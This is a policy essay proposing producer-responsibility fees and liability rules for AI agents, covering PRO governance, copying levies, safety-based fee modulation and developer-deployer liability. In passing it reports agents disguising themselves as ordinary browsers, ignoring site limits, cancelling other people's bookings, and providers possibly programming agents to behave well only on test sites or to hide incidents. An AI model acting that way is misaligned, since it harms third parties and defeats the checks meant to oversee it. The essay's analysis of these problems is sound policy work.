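A government can allow a single PRO, let several compete, or run the scheme itself. CIRCPACK's comparison of packaging schemes suggested that good regulation matters more to recycling than this choice does. But the choice affects who controls the money and what tends to go wrong.

A single PRO is fairly easy to supervise, because the regulator has only one plan to approve and one set of accounts to read. But without a competing PRO, there are no other prices to show whether it charges too much. Oregon's only approved PRO is Circular Action Alliance, a non-profit whose state board includes Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, McDonald's and Target. Its founding members have lent it more than $41 million, and its fees must be high enough to cover its debts. The founders therefore have an interest in the fees paid by other companies, including some of their competitors.

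If the largest AI companies ran a PRO for agents, they could favour themselves without breaking any rule. A flat membership fee of $50,000 would be negligible for them but might put a start-up out of business. They would also share an interest in paying website owners as little as possible. French municipalities similarly complain that producers pay too little for packaging.

Competing producer responsibility organisations (PROs) have more reason to keep their costs down, because a producer can leave. They also have reason to please their largest customers. Reloop reports that Interzero, one of Germany's for-profit PROs, charges €1,500 per tonne to a company with 100 kilograms of plastic packaging and about €955 per tonne to one with 1,000 tonnes. These prices are consistent with a flat charge of €25 per customer plus a rate per tonne that is higher for small quantities. The flat charge may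 reflect the cost of managing an account, but Reloop argues that the discounts for large customers break the EU's rule on equal treatment.

PROs can also be competitors in name only. Until 2018, France had two PROs for household packaging, but one owned most of the other. French state auditors found in 2016 that the government could not reliably check whether payments matched the real cost of handling waste, and that nothing happened when PROs missed their recycling targets. France rewrote its rules in 2020 to set clearer conditions for approving PROs and stronger sanctions.

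In a state-run scheme, ministers and officials control the money, and producers can't influence it through board seats. However, the government then supervises itself and may be tempted to spend the money on something else or set fees for political reasons. Croatia charges the same producer fee for every kind of drinks container in its deposit system, although glass is heavier than aluminium and worth less as scrap. Reloop takes this as a sign that some materials are subsidising others.

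Secrecy is a problem in private schemes generally. Reloop finds that national PROs typically do not publish the detailed methods behind their fees, despite an EU requirement to establish costs transparently. Companies can legitimately keep their sales figures confidential, but that does not justify hiding the fee formula. For agents, a single PRO with a published formula and audited accounts would probably work best, provided a separate body, with no agent providers on its board, decided who received the money.

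### The challenge to Oregon's law

American courts are now considering how much power a government may give to an organisation like this. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors (NAW), a trade group, sued Oregon in July 2025, arguing that the state's packaging law burdened trade between states and unconstitutionally gave public power to a private body run by interested companies. In February 2026, Judge Michael Simon found the questions serious enough to stop Oregon from enforcing the law against NAW's members until a trial.

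The trial showed that the state had checked little of the fee calculation. Circular Action Alliance gives each of 60 materials a "cost to manage", adds a share of general costs and multiplies the result by the weight each company reports. The state's Department of Environmental Quality had never asked for the formula for each material's cost, or for the thousands of data points behind it. Its specialist instead compared the resulting figures with the state's own research and questioned those that looked wrong.

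On 27 August 2026 Simon upheld the law. He accepted that a PRO might have selfish reasons for setting a fee, but found that the state had kept the final decision. It had ordered changes to the PRO's method before approving the plan, and only the state could impose civil penalties. He relied on a 2025 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a private company to estimate the cost of a telephone and internet subsidy because a federal agency had to approve the company's figures.

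Simon also treated membership of Circular Action Alliance as voluntary, because producers could form another PRO, arrange their own recycling or stop selling in Oregon. This is probably the weakest part of the ruling, since few distributors could form a new PRO to avoid a bill they disliked. O'Melveny's *Federal District Court in Oregon Rejects Industry Challenge to State EPR Law* (2026), a law firm commentary, points out that a new PRO would have to pay $150,000 for a review of its plan and then millions of dollars a year to the state, and would have to share infrastructure costs with the existing PRO.

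The size of the PRO's reserves could also come up on appeal. O'Melveny reports that the PRO collected $145.5 million in fees for 2025 and spent $56.5 million, leaving about $90 million. (Its total revenue was $167.9 million, from nearly 3,000 producers, according to *By the numbers* (Rachal and Quinn, 2026).) Simon accepted that a new programme may need reserves and that the money could reduce later fees, but O'Melveny doesn't think he adequately explained why it was reasonable for the PRO to keep 62% of what producers had paid.

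NAW filed a notice of appeal on 24 September, and Oregon can enforce the law during the appeal, according to Nutter's *Environment & Energy Insights (September 2026)*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Similar cases are pending against Colorado and California, and a hearing on the request to suspend California's law is due in January 2027.

Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Upholds Oregon Packaging EPR Law* suggests that the ruling may encourage states to emphasise the features that Simon relied on, such as written standards for the PRO, government approval of its plan and fee method, and state enforcement. An American fee on agents would need all of these. It would be sensible to go further than Oregon and let the regulator see the whole formula, including the data, which would reduce the legal risk and might also help it find mistakes.

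### Getting the money to those who bear the costs

A packaging PRO pays fairly few municipalities and contractors, but a fund for agents might owe $40 a year to each of 200,000 websites. If every site filed a claim and each claim cost $15 to check, the fund would spend $3 million to distribute $8 million. But many site owners would not bother to apply, and those with the most staff would probably collect the most money.

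A formula avoids most of that work. The fund could measure the costs at a sample of sites, calculate an average for each type of site and level of agent traffic, and pay other sites that average. A small library would then receive the same rate per visit as a large retailer. The formula would overpay some sites and underpay others, and it might reward a site for attracting agents it didn't need to deal with. Paying only part of the average cost would weaken that incentive. Owners could claim separately for unusual losses above, say, $1,000, where checking the evidence would be worth the expense.

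Grants would suit the maintainers of open-source software better. A volunteer who spends three hours on a worthless security report may have no invoice to submit, and paying per report would encourage people to send more of them. The fund could instead pay someone to sort reports for several projects, or finance software that filters them. Grants might also help with booking systems, since repairing one widely used program would protect every gym that runs it. But a committee would have to choose who receives a grant, and well-known projects tend to be better at applying.

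Courts should not have to apply to a fund financed by companies that may appear before them. A government could instead estimate the cost of the extra work that agents cause and have the fund pay that amount into the general court budget. Public offices could receive money in the same way, through whichever ministry pays their staff. The fund should pay only for the extra work, because courts dealt with bad filings before anyone used AI to write them.

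### Private copying levies

Copyright law has handled a similar problem for sixty years. When people began taping music at home, composers could not tell who was copying what, and German courts would not let them demand the names of everyone who bought a tape recorder. In 1965 Germany made recorder manufacturers pay a levy instead, capped at 5% of their sales revenue. The manufacturers had not copied anything, but there were few of them and they could add the levy to the price.

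Many European countries now charge such levies on phones and other devices that can store copies. Around 2020, France charged €14 for a new phone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage. Germany charged €6.25 for a phone sold to a consumer and half as much for one sold to a business. The French levies raised roughly €250 million to €300 million a year, far more than composers could have collected from individual listeners.

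France uses surveys of what people copy to divide the money between music, video, text and images. By law, a quarter goes to festivals, training and other cultural projects. Authors get half of the remaining music money, and performers and record producers get a quarter each. Collecting societies then use sales, broadcasting and similar data to estimate what each member should receive, so a composer doesn't have to prove that anyone copied a particular song. An agent fund could combine a formula and grants in much the same way.

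Foreign sellers have also made the levies harder to collect. Opus, a German company, sold blank discs online to Dutch customers under terms that made the customer the importer, and paid no levy in either country. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had to ensure the levy was collected, if necessary from the foreign seller. A provider of agents might try similar terms, under which each user "imports" the agent and owes the fee. The law should rule that out from the start.

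Another ruling, in 2010, found that a country may not charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment clearly meant for professional use. A fee on agents should likewise exclude those that work only inside a company's own systems, where no third party bears the cost. Leaving them out of the count would be simpler than charging everyone and offering refunds, which many companies would never claim.

Canada's levy lost most of its revenue because its legal definition fell behind the technology. It applied to blank media such as recordable CDs, and the courts refused to extend it to digital music players. Revenue fell from about C$38 million in 2004 to less than C$3 million in 2016, as people stopped buying blank CDs but carried on copying music. A fee that applied only to agents that operate a web browser could fail in the same way once most agents used direct connections between programs instead.

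## Setting the fee so that safer agents cost less

A producer responsibility organisation (PRO) usually sets its fees by estimating what it will spend in a year and dividing the total among its members. Each producer pays

fee = *s* × *C*

where *C* is the cost pool and *s* is the producer's share, normally its share of sales. If a producer improves its product and reduces the pool by *D*, its own fee falls by only *s* × *D*. Its competitors get the rest of the saving.

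Suppose three AI agent providers of equal size share a pool of $60 million, so each pays $20 million. One of them could spend $4 million on a check that stops its agents from cancelling other people's reservations, which would cut the pool by $10 million. The check would save $6 million overall, but the provider's own fee would fall by only $3.3 million. The provider doesn't add the check because it would lose about $0.7 million by doing so.

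If each provider paid the costs of its own agents instead, the same check would cut its fee from $20 million to $10 million. The provider would spend the $4 million on the check and save $6 million overall.

Under equal shares, all three would gain if they all added the check. The pool would fall to $30 million, and each would pay a $10 million fee plus $4 million for the check, $6 million less than before. But each does better by leaving the check to the others. If two have already added it, the third pays $13.3 million without it and $14 million with it. The incentive to add the check is weakest for small firms, since a start-up with 1% of the market gets back one cent of every dollar it saves the pool.

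Electronics schemes have had this problem since they began. Reid Lifset, a Yale researcher who has studied producer responsibility since the early 1990s, described it to Heffernan (2023) in *Using eco-modulation to revive eco-design*. If Lenovo has 30% of the market, it pays 30% of the cost of handling that type of waste, even if it makes its own laptops much easier to recycle. Its bill would fall by only 30% of what the better design saved, and only once people threw those laptops away. Many schemes use this year's fees to pay for this year's waste, so a manufacturer that designs a better refrigerator may wait ten years for any saving. A safer agent, by contrast, reduces costs as soon as people start using it.

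The most direct remedy is individual responsibility, under which each producer pays for its own products. *Extended Producer Responsibility for E-Waste*, a theoretical study, finds that this gives better design incentives than a collective scheme, where even makers of high-end products may prefer to benefit from their competitors' improvements instead of making their own. But few individual schemes exist. The OECD's *Design for Environment Incentives from Extended Producer Responsibility* (2015) explains that collecting each brand separately costs more, that shops and municipalities dislike sorting by brand, and that small firms could struggle to enter the market.

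*Design Incentives Under Collective Extended Producer Responsibility* models collective schemes that producers are free to leave. It finds that a stable scheme, one that producers don't leave, can match individual responsibility on design and sometimes beat it, depending on how much producers save by sharing facilities. A scheme has to reward careful producers to keep them. In the example above, a provider that had added the check would cause $10 million of costs and pay $16.7 million, so it would leave if it could deal with its own costs for less.

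For agents, the fund could sample errors at booking sites, work out whose agents made them and charge each provider accordingly. Washington State's electronics scheme similarly samples discarded equipment to divide the cost between brands. But it charges every brand the same amount per unit, so a maker saves nothing by making a laptop easier to recycle. A fund for agents would need to record what each error cost to correct, as well as how many there were.

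Sampling would work much better for large providers than for small ones. If an agent makes one costly error in every 100,000 actions, a provider with a billion actions a year can expect 10,000 errors, and chance will rarely move that figure by more than about 2%. A provider with a million actions a year can expect 10 errors, but could easily have 5 one year and 16 the next without changing its software, which would more than triple its fee. Small providers need a fee based on something steadier, such as the agent's design.

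### Bonuses, penalties and finer categories

Fee modulation takes three main forms. In a bonus scheme, every producer owes a basic fee, and those that meet a design standard get a reduction. In a penalty scheme, the basic fee is low, and producers that miss the standard pay extra. A finely graded scheme divides products into narrow categories, each with a fee that reflects its costs, so a small improvement can lower the fee slightly.

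The fee differences vary enormously, and Lifset told Heffernan that some bonuses and penalties were "ridiculously small". In 2015, a French scheme doubled the fee for a mobile phone without a standard charger, but only from 1 cent to 2. In Belgium, the fee was €2.70 for an optical smoke detector and €30 for an ionic one, which may be radioactive when discarded. The Belgian difference could easily persuade a manufacturer to change its product, but the French one could not.

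A small fee difference can be enough to encourage an improvement that also costs little. The OECD paper cites research on televisions with fasteners that cut disassembly time by 70%. Where labour costs more than €7 an hour, a fee difference of less than 10 cents per television could strengthen the incentive to use them.

A modest discount would also be enough in the example of the three providers. The provider considering the check is only $0.7 million short of breaking even. If the PRO gave it a $1 million discount and charged the other two an extra $0.5 million each, it would pay $15.7 million in fees and $4 million for the check, a total of $19.7 million instead of $20 million. The other two would pay $17.2 million each and still be better off than before. The PRO doesn't have to trace every cost to the right provider, as long as the discount covers the shortfall.

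Producers are unlikely to agree on such discounts by themselves, since those with worse designs would be voting to raise their own fees. The OECD paper adds that letting competitors set the fee differences among themselves could encourage collusion, and that each new criterion costs money to administer. For agents, the regulator should choose a small number of criteria.

### An experiment with 377 professionals

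Joltreau and CIRCPACK had to compare real packaging schemes, in which many things change at once, whereas researchers in a laboratory can change only the fee. For *Testing eco-modulation policy incentives*, Maximilian Erdmann and Gari Walkowitz asked 377 professionals with management experience to each design a product for an imaginary company. Participants chose an eco-design level from 1 to 3, with 3 the greenest, and a weight of 1, 2 or 3 kilograms.

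Participants kept the profit from the design they chose. Before any fee, this was €12 for the least green design, €10 for the middle one and €8 for the greenest. The researchers bought more carbon certificates when someone chose a greener design. Weight affected profit only if the fee depended on it. The researchers assigned each participant one of five fee systems, rotating through them as people enrolled.

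| System | Fee | Mean eco-design (1 to 3) | Mean fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | None | 2.05 | None |
| Weight fee | €1, €3 or €5, rising with weight | 2.01 | €2.41 |
| Bonus | €4, reduced to €1 for the greenest design | 2.72 | €1.57 |
| Penalty | €1, raised to €4 for the other two designs | 2.65 | €1.70 |
| Finely graded | €5, €3 or €1, falling as the design improves | 2.60 | €1.79 |

The weight fee cut the average weight from 1.97 kg to 1.66 kg and had no significant effect on eco-design. All three modulated fees led to greener designs. The bonus and penalty systems charged identical amounts and differed only in wording. The penalty worked no better than the bonus, although Erdmann and Walkowitz had expected it to because people often dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. The finely graded fee, which made every design equally profitable, also did no better than the other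 two, and the differences between the three were small enough to be chance.

The PRO, played by the researchers, collected less under the modulated fees because so many participants qualified for the lowest rate. Its costs also fell, and it faced about €1 of environmental costs for every €1 it collected. Under the weight fee, it faced €1.92 for every €1, because participants had saved on fees by choosing lighter products that did just as much damage.

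The fees also weakened the influence of personal values. With no fee, people who cared more about nature chose noticeably greener designs. This link was much weaker under the bonus and disappeared under the finely graded fee, mainly because of a change among women. Erdmann and Walkowitz think that payment crowded out people's own motivation. Values may also have made less difference once most people were choosing the greenest design, but designs were almost as green under the penalty, and there the link weakened very little overall. If crowding out is real, engineers who now add safeguards because they think it's right might do less once their company has a fee that seems to settle the matter.

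The fees took 30% of average profit, whereas real fees are at most a few percent of a product's price. *Testing eco-modulation policy incentives* defends the figure because real fees are 1–3% of the price and net profit is often only 5–10% of it. A fee of 2.4% of the price would take 30% of an 8% margin, but only if the company couldn't raise its price at all. Many real fees are also much smaller. A fee of 0.1% of the price, the low end of Zero Waste Europe's range, would take just over 1% of the same margin.

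Companies also don't usually behave like the participants who faced no fee. The greenest design cost those participants a third of the highest possible profit, yet their average choice was slightly above the middle level. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to whatever a fee rewards, but Erdmann and Walkowitz claim to have found only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### What to count

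American electronics schemes have had much the same result as the experiment's weight fee. Minnesota and Washington base each manufacturer's obligations on the weight it sells. Alev, Atasu and colleagues point out that this rewards smaller and lighter products, but not products that are less toxic or easier to take apart. *Extended Producer Responsibility and Product Design*, which combines economic theory with case studies, reaches a similar conclusion about producer responsibility in general.

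A fee on agents would produce its own equivalent of the lighter bottle, depending on what it counted.

| Basis of the fee | What it rewards | How a provider could game it | Equivalent of a lighter bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Low prices | Bundle the agent with other services | Free agents funded by advertising |
| Tokens | Less processing | Move work to software outside the count | Agents that check less |
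| Actions | Fewer changes to other parties' systems | Leave the last click to the user | Fewer but larger orders |
| Requests to outside sites | Fewer visits | Disguise visits as a person's | Agents that rely on old copies of pages |
| Recorded incidents | Fewer errors, or fewer records of them | Stop looking for errors | Errors that are hard to notice |

Revenue is the easiest to audit, but it says little about harm. A free agent can cancel as many reservations as an expensive one.

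Bornstein and Bedi consider a tax on tokens promising because it would penalise wasteful use of AI. But token counts are a poor measure of what an agent costs a website. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's tool for reading web pages used roughly 8 to 22 times as many tokens as the basic version on the same small pages. A token tax would have risen by the same factor.

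The number of requests tracks the cost of server load more closely. Chen and colleagues set up their own websites, asked several companies' search agents questions about the pages and recorded every visit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents typically made one request per question, while xAI's made six. A fee per request would give xAI a good reason to investigate the difference.

The same fee would encourage providers to keep copies of pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another's question, and kept doing so for between half an hour and a day or more after the page had changed. This spares the website some visits, but an agent that plans a trip from yesterday's timetable may book the wrong train. Counting visits is also a poor way to measure value. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *terms.txt* that Cloudflare started moving towards paying publishers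 when their content appears in an answer for this reason in July 2026, a year after it began testing payment per request.

Chowdhury proposes that a website return a signed receipt for every request it serves and keep its own log. A PRO could use these receipts to check what providers report. The receipts would help only with agents that sign their requests, since the website has to know whose request it was.

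A fee based on the number of actions an agent takes tracks the cost of mistaken bookings and orders most closely, and a regulator can close the obvious loopholes. If an agent puts ten bookings into one request, the provider should report ten actions. Filling in a form should also count as an action, even if the agent leaves the user to submit it.

Charging a fee for each recorded incident discourages providers from looking for incidents, even though these are in theory the best measure of harm. The regulator could reduce this problem by charging much more for an incident that somebody else finds first. If a self-reported error cost the provider $100 and one that a website reported cost $1,000, the provider would save money on average by reporting any error with more than a 10% chance of being discovered. Many errors are less likely than that to be discovered, so websites would still need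 an easy way to report them.

The best fee would probably combine a small charge per request, for server load, with a larger charge per action. Providers would pay both, and the regulator would raise or lower the charge per action according to how safe the agent was.

### Features that could earn a discount

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that few had the obvious safety features. It relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so some may have had features that their providers never described. Chen and colleagues ran tests between September and November 2026, but only on agents that search and read pages. Together, the two studies give a rough idea of where a discount might make a difference.

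Identification is the natural place to start because nobody can check the other features without it. Only 7 of the 30 agents had published stable names and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them, and 6 imitated an ordinary browser on a person's computer. In the later tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents identified themselves by name, while xAI's presented itself as a Mac browser. Most of a random sample of 100 xAI requests did not come from hosting companies.

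Providers can lose business by identifying their agents. Cloudflare planned to block agents by default on pages with advertising, for websites that joined it from 15 September 2026. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops treat agents, describes a similar block as already in force on one large network. An agent that identifies itself may therefore lose access to pages that a disguised agent can read. If this costs a provider $2 million a year in lost business, a discount of $500,000 won't persuade it to identify its agents. A large surcharge on unidentified agents might, if the regulator could detect them.

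Rate limits would help with server load. A busy website can send a Retry-After message, which asks a program to wait a stated time before trying again. Chen and colleagues asked agents to wait ten seconds, and none waited and then tried again. Anthropic's agent gave up, which spared the website but left the user without an answer. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, OpenAI's agent followed one redirect, Anthropic's followed nine and xAI's followed between 57 and 77. Fixing this should be cheap, so even a small discount might be enough.

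Website owners also use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Of the three companies' agents, only Anthropic's visibly requested the file. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and Perplexity, an AI search company, compares its assistant to a human assistant. This argument has some merit, since nobody expects a person's browser to obey robots.txt. Whoever sets the fee would have to decide which site rules an agent must respect to get a discount. Limits on speed and on the number of bookings seem reasonable, but a shop shouldn't be able to raise a competitor's fee by banning its agent.

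Logs matter mainly after something has gone wrong. Of the 30 agents, 10 gave users a detailed record of their actions and another 6 gave a summary. These records help the user, but not the stranger whose reservation disappears. To earn a discount, a provider should have to answer a website's query about an action within a few days. It shouldn't have to keep every log forever, because a complete record of an agent's actions would reveal a lot about the person using it.

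Some agents ask the user before taking a risky step. Staufer and colleagues found that four browser agents asked before steps such as logging in and paying, and three coding agents asked before changing files or running commands. Perplexity's Comet browser carried on without asking once it had started.

A confirmation step might not have saved the place on the gym waiting list. Cancelling a reservation is neither a login nor a payment, so it might not trigger one, and the user would lose nothing by approving it. Users also tend to click "yes" without reading if an agent asks too often. The largest discount would therefore go to agents that refuse to change other people's records and ask for confirmation before irreversible steps that affect the user.

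A regulator could check several of these features cheaply, as Chen and colleagues did, with test websites that log every visit and show a different code on each page to reveal what the agent has read. It should change the sites' addresses often, so that a provider can't program its agents to behave well only on test sites.

The results should put agents into a few broad bands, because tests of agents won't be precise enough to set fees directly. Lifset praised Oregon for requiring studies of packaging's environmental effects without turning the results directly into fees, since those studies are also too imprecise. Lifset also warned that producers may ignore incentives that differ between jurisdictions. A provider that sells the same agent in thirty countries would respond much better to one shared list of features than to thirty separate ones.

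### When one improvement undermines another

Improving a design in one respect can make it worse in another. *Design Implications of Extended Producer Responsibility for Durable Products* models a manufacturer that can reduce its recycling bill by making each product easier to recycle or by making products last longer, so that fewer need recycling. Often it can't do both, because a tough, well-sealed product may be hard to take apart.

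Stricter rules can then backfire. In the model, higher targets for how many products are collected and for how much of each product is recycled push design in opposite directions, and either can make products less recyclable or less durable. A numerical example based on solar panels suggests that tougher EU rules could lead manufacturers to choose panels that last longer but are harder to recycle, which would raise greenhouse gas emissions. This result comes from a calibrated model, not from observations of what manufacturers have done.

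Agents can similarly be designed to make fewer errors or to make errors that are easier to correct. Suppose one version of a booking agent makes 100 errors a month that cost $2 each to correct, because it keeps a clear record and a way to reverse each change, while another makes only 40 errors that cost $10 each. A fee per error would favour the second version, even though its errors cost third parties $400 a month, compared with $200 for the first. The fund should therefore charge for the number of errors multiplied by the average cost of correcting one, and should check both figures before giving a discount.

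### A cap on the total

The European Union's *Directive 2008/98/EC* (2008), or Waste Framework Directive, caps fees at the cost of efficient waste services. Since 2018 it has also generally required fees to cover the cost of separate collection, transport and treatment, minus income such as sales of recycled material, plus the cost of informing the public and gathering data. Governments may sometimes let producers pay less, but usually at least 80% of the necessary costs. Where possible, collective schemes must vary their fees according to features such as a product's durability, ease of repair and hazardous content.

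The cap applies to the scheme as a whole, so one producer can pay more than the costs its product creates and another can pay less. A PRO therefore has to balance its discounts against its surcharges. Suppose agents take 4 billion actions a year and the fund needs $8 million. The regulator sets rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 cents per action for three safety bands. If agents in the safest band take 2 billion actions, those in the middle band 1.5 billion and those in the least safe band 0.5 billion, the fund collects $7 million. Unless the safer agents have also reduced the fund's costs by $1 million, all three rates must rise by a seventh the following year.

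A cap of this kind would leave out any harm the fund doesn't pay for. If agents caused $20 million of harm a year and the fund compensated websites for $8 million of it, the capped fee would average 0.2 cents per action, while a corrective tax would be 0.5 cents. Providers would have too little reason to prevent the other $12 million in harm.

A government could keep the cap on the fund, impose a separate surcharge on agents in the worst band, and send the proceeds to the treasury. The fund would then have no reason to inflate its costs, and the total charge on an unsafe agent could still be far more than its share of those costs.

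### Who finally pays

Providers would pass at least part of the fee on to their customers. According to the OECD paper, producers can be expected to include their costs in the price. The paper calls this an indirect form of the polluter-pays principle, since the people who buy the product end up paying for its waste. With agents, the user who wanted the gym class would help pay for correcting the agents' mistakes.

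In a simple competitive market, customers pay *S* / (*S* + *D*) of a fee charged on every agent, where *S* measures how strongly sellers respond to a change in price and *D* how strongly buyers do. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, customers pay 75% of the fee. If they could easily make their own bookings, *D* might also be 3, and they would pay half, with the other half coming out of providers' profits.

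Providers can't pass on the extra fee for unsafe agents as easily as the basic fee. Suppose two providers pay 0.1 cents per action and a third pays 0.4 cents because its agents make more mistakes. If the third provider's agents take a billion actions a year, it pays $3 million more than it would at the lower rate. It can't easily recover that from its customers, because they could switch to a competitor that pays less. Varying the fee by safety can therefore put pressure on a careless provider even when customers pay most of the basic fee. The pressure is weaker if customers can't switch, for instance because their employer chose the agent.

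Schemes also differ on whether customers should see the fee. Quebec bars companies from listing it separately on a bill, in the hope that they will try harder to reduce a cost they must include in their own price. According to the OECD paper, there is no consensus on whether this works.

Many customers of AI agents wouldn't notice the fee. At 0.2 cents per action, someone who pays $20 a month for an agent that takes 500 actions would generate $1 in fees. If the provider raised the subscription to $21, the user would pay the extra dollar whether the agent took 5 actions or 5,000, and would have no reason to use it more carefully. The provider would still save 0.2 cents on every action its agents didn't take.

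## Dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

A producer fee can cover small losses that nobody would sue over. When a victim can trace a large loss to a particular agent, a court or legislature has to decide which of the developer, deployer and user should pay. That decision also affects future victims, because a party that expects to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it.

Most scholars who write about this treat the developer and the system provider as a single "developer". In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) does so because he thinks the same principles would apply to dividing liability between the two.

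### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. An American test named after Judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing €10,000 counts as €100. Under this test, leaving out a €30 safeguard was negligent if it would have prevented €40 of expected harm, but reasonable if it would have prevented only €20.

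Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. A strictly liable company will still buy only the safeguards that cost less than the damages they prevent. It will spend €30 to avoid €40 in damages, but not to avoid €20. In theory, strict liability and negligence therefore produce the same amount of care.

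However, a court needs different information to apply negligence than to apply strict liability. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) gives the example of a failure that causes €1 million of harm and had a 5% chance of happening, which a careful firm would have cut to 1%. Carelessness accounts for four-fifths of the risk, so under negligence the firm should pay €800,000. The court has to estimate both percentages to reach that figure, whereas under strict liability it awards the full €1 million. Buiten and colleagues therefore prefer strict liability for rare failures that hurt many people at once, which would include the worst intrusions by agents.

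Economists generally want liability to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. This is good advice when only one party can do anything about the harm, but with AI agents at least two parties usually can.

### A worked example

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to make and change hotel bookings. Each year, the agent has a 1% chance of cancelling another group's block of rooms, which would cost that group €10,000. The expected harm is €100 per agent per year.

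The developer can spend €30 per agent on testing and safeguards, which cuts the expected harm from €100 to €60. The travel company, which is the deployer, can spend €10 on limiting what the agent may change and checking some of its work. That alone cuts the harm to €75. If both take care, the harm falls to €40. The total cost of care and harm is €100 if nobody takes care, €90 if only the developer does, €85 if only the deployer does and €80 if both do.

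If only the developer is liable, it spends €30 on care and pays €60 in damages, because without care it would pay €100 in damages. The travel company owes nothing whether or not it spends its €10, so it doesn't spend it, and the total cost is €90.

If only the travel company is liable, it takes care, because spending €10 reduces the damages it pays from €100 to €75. But the developer has no reason to spend €30, so the total is €85.

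Now suppose the developer is strictly liable unless the travel company was careless, in which case the travel company pays. Carelessness would cost the travel company €60 or €100 in expected damages, depending on whether the developer takes care, so it spends the €10 on care. Expecting this, the developer also takes care, because €30 for care plus €40 in expected damages is less than the €75 in expected damages it would face without care. The total cost is €80, the lowest possible.

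| Rule | Who takes care | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Nobody | €0 | €0 | €100 | €100 |
| Only the developer is strictly liable | Developer | €90 | €0 | €0 | €90 |
| Only the deployer is strictly liable | Deployer | €0 | €85 | €0 | €85 |
| Each pays half the harm | Deployer | €37.50 | €47.50 | €0 | €85 |
| Each is liable only if careless | Both | €30 | €10 | €40 | €80 |
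| Developer is strictly liable unless the deployer was careless | Both | €70 | €10 | €0 | €80 |

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a similar rule, manufacturer residual liability, for robots. Operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest.

Splitting the harm equally works less well. When the travel company is careful, the developer's care prevents €35 of harm but costs €30, and the developer would save only €17.50 by taking it. No other split works either, because the developer would have to bear at least 86% of the harm for its care to pay off, and the travel company at least half, which adds up to more than 100%. Buiten and colleagues find the same weakness in sharing rules generally when courts can't tell who was careless.

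The example also shows the limits of looking for the least-cost avoider. The travel company can prevent €25 of harm for €10, which is better value than the developer preventing €40 for €30, yet making the travel company solely liable leaves the total at €85. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) criticises European proposals for trying to find the least-cost avoider among operators who each control a different part of the risk.

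The €80 total depends on whether a court can recognise carelessness. If nobody could prove that the travel company had been careless, it would save its €10 and the total would rise to €90, which is worse than making it solely liable. A rule that made the travel company strictly liable unless the developer was careless would also reach €80, but the court would then have to judge how well the developer had trained and tested its model, which is probably harder than finding out whether a travel company limited its agent's permissions.

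One remedy is to make each party prove that it took care. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. Otherwise, a firm could protect itself by keeping poor records.

A court may know that a party was careless but not whether care would have prevented the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, in which the careless party pays the loss multiplied by the probability that its carelessness caused it. If the travel company was careful and the developer wasn't, better design would have prevented 35 of every 75 losses, so the developer would owe 47% of the €10,000, or about €4,670. Since such a loss has a 0.75% chance of happening, the developer expects to pay €35 a year for being careless,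 so spending €30 on care is still worthwhile.

### When a contract reaches the same result

Even if the law makes only the developer liable, the two firms may reach €80 on their own. The travel company's €10 of care would save the developer €20 in damages, so the developer could offer a €15 discount to customers who take care. Both firms would be €5 better off. If only the travel company is liable, it could pay the developer €32 extra for a safer agent, which would cost the developer €30 and save the travel company €35.

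The economist Ronald Coase is known for the general version of this argument. If parties can bargain cheaply and know the relevant facts, they will find the cheapest arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. But the bargain has to cost less than it saves. It saves €10 per agent when the developer is liable and only €5 when the travel company is. A large chain might negotiate with the developer, whereas a small agency will probably accept whatever terms are on the developer's website.

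Bargaining also fails when a buyer can't tell what it is paying for. The travel company won't pay €32 for extra testing if it can't check whether the developer has done it. Published tests by an independent body would help, but Herbosch doubts that information can solve the whole problem, because a developer can't warn customers about behaviour it can't predict.

A contract between the two firms also doesn't compensate the group that lost its rooms. The firms bargain over damages only because the law gives the group a claim against at least one of them. Without that claim, neither firm would have a financial reason to take care, and the group would bear the full €100 loss.

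### Taking more care and running fewer agents

When both firms take care, each agent still causes €40 of expected harm. Suppose the travel company could run another agent that would earn it €25 a year after its own costs, including the cost of care. Under a negligence rule, neither firm would owe anything if both took care, so the company would run the agent and leave other people with €40 of expected harm. If the company had to pay for that harm, it would not run the agent.

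Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something (the level of care) and how much of it they do (the level of activity). Negligence liability mainly controls care. Li and colleagues explain that only the party that bears the remaining harm has a reason to reduce its activity.

This would also work if the developer were strictly liable instead of the travel company. The developer would probably add about €40 to the yearly price of each agent, so the travel company would again decide against running one that earned it only €25. Guerra and colleagues call this a "percolation effect". A flat subscription would weaken it, as with the producer fee.

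Weil considers this gap one of the main weaknesses of negligence. If the driver of a large car hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or required such a large car. A court might likewise ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the agent at all.

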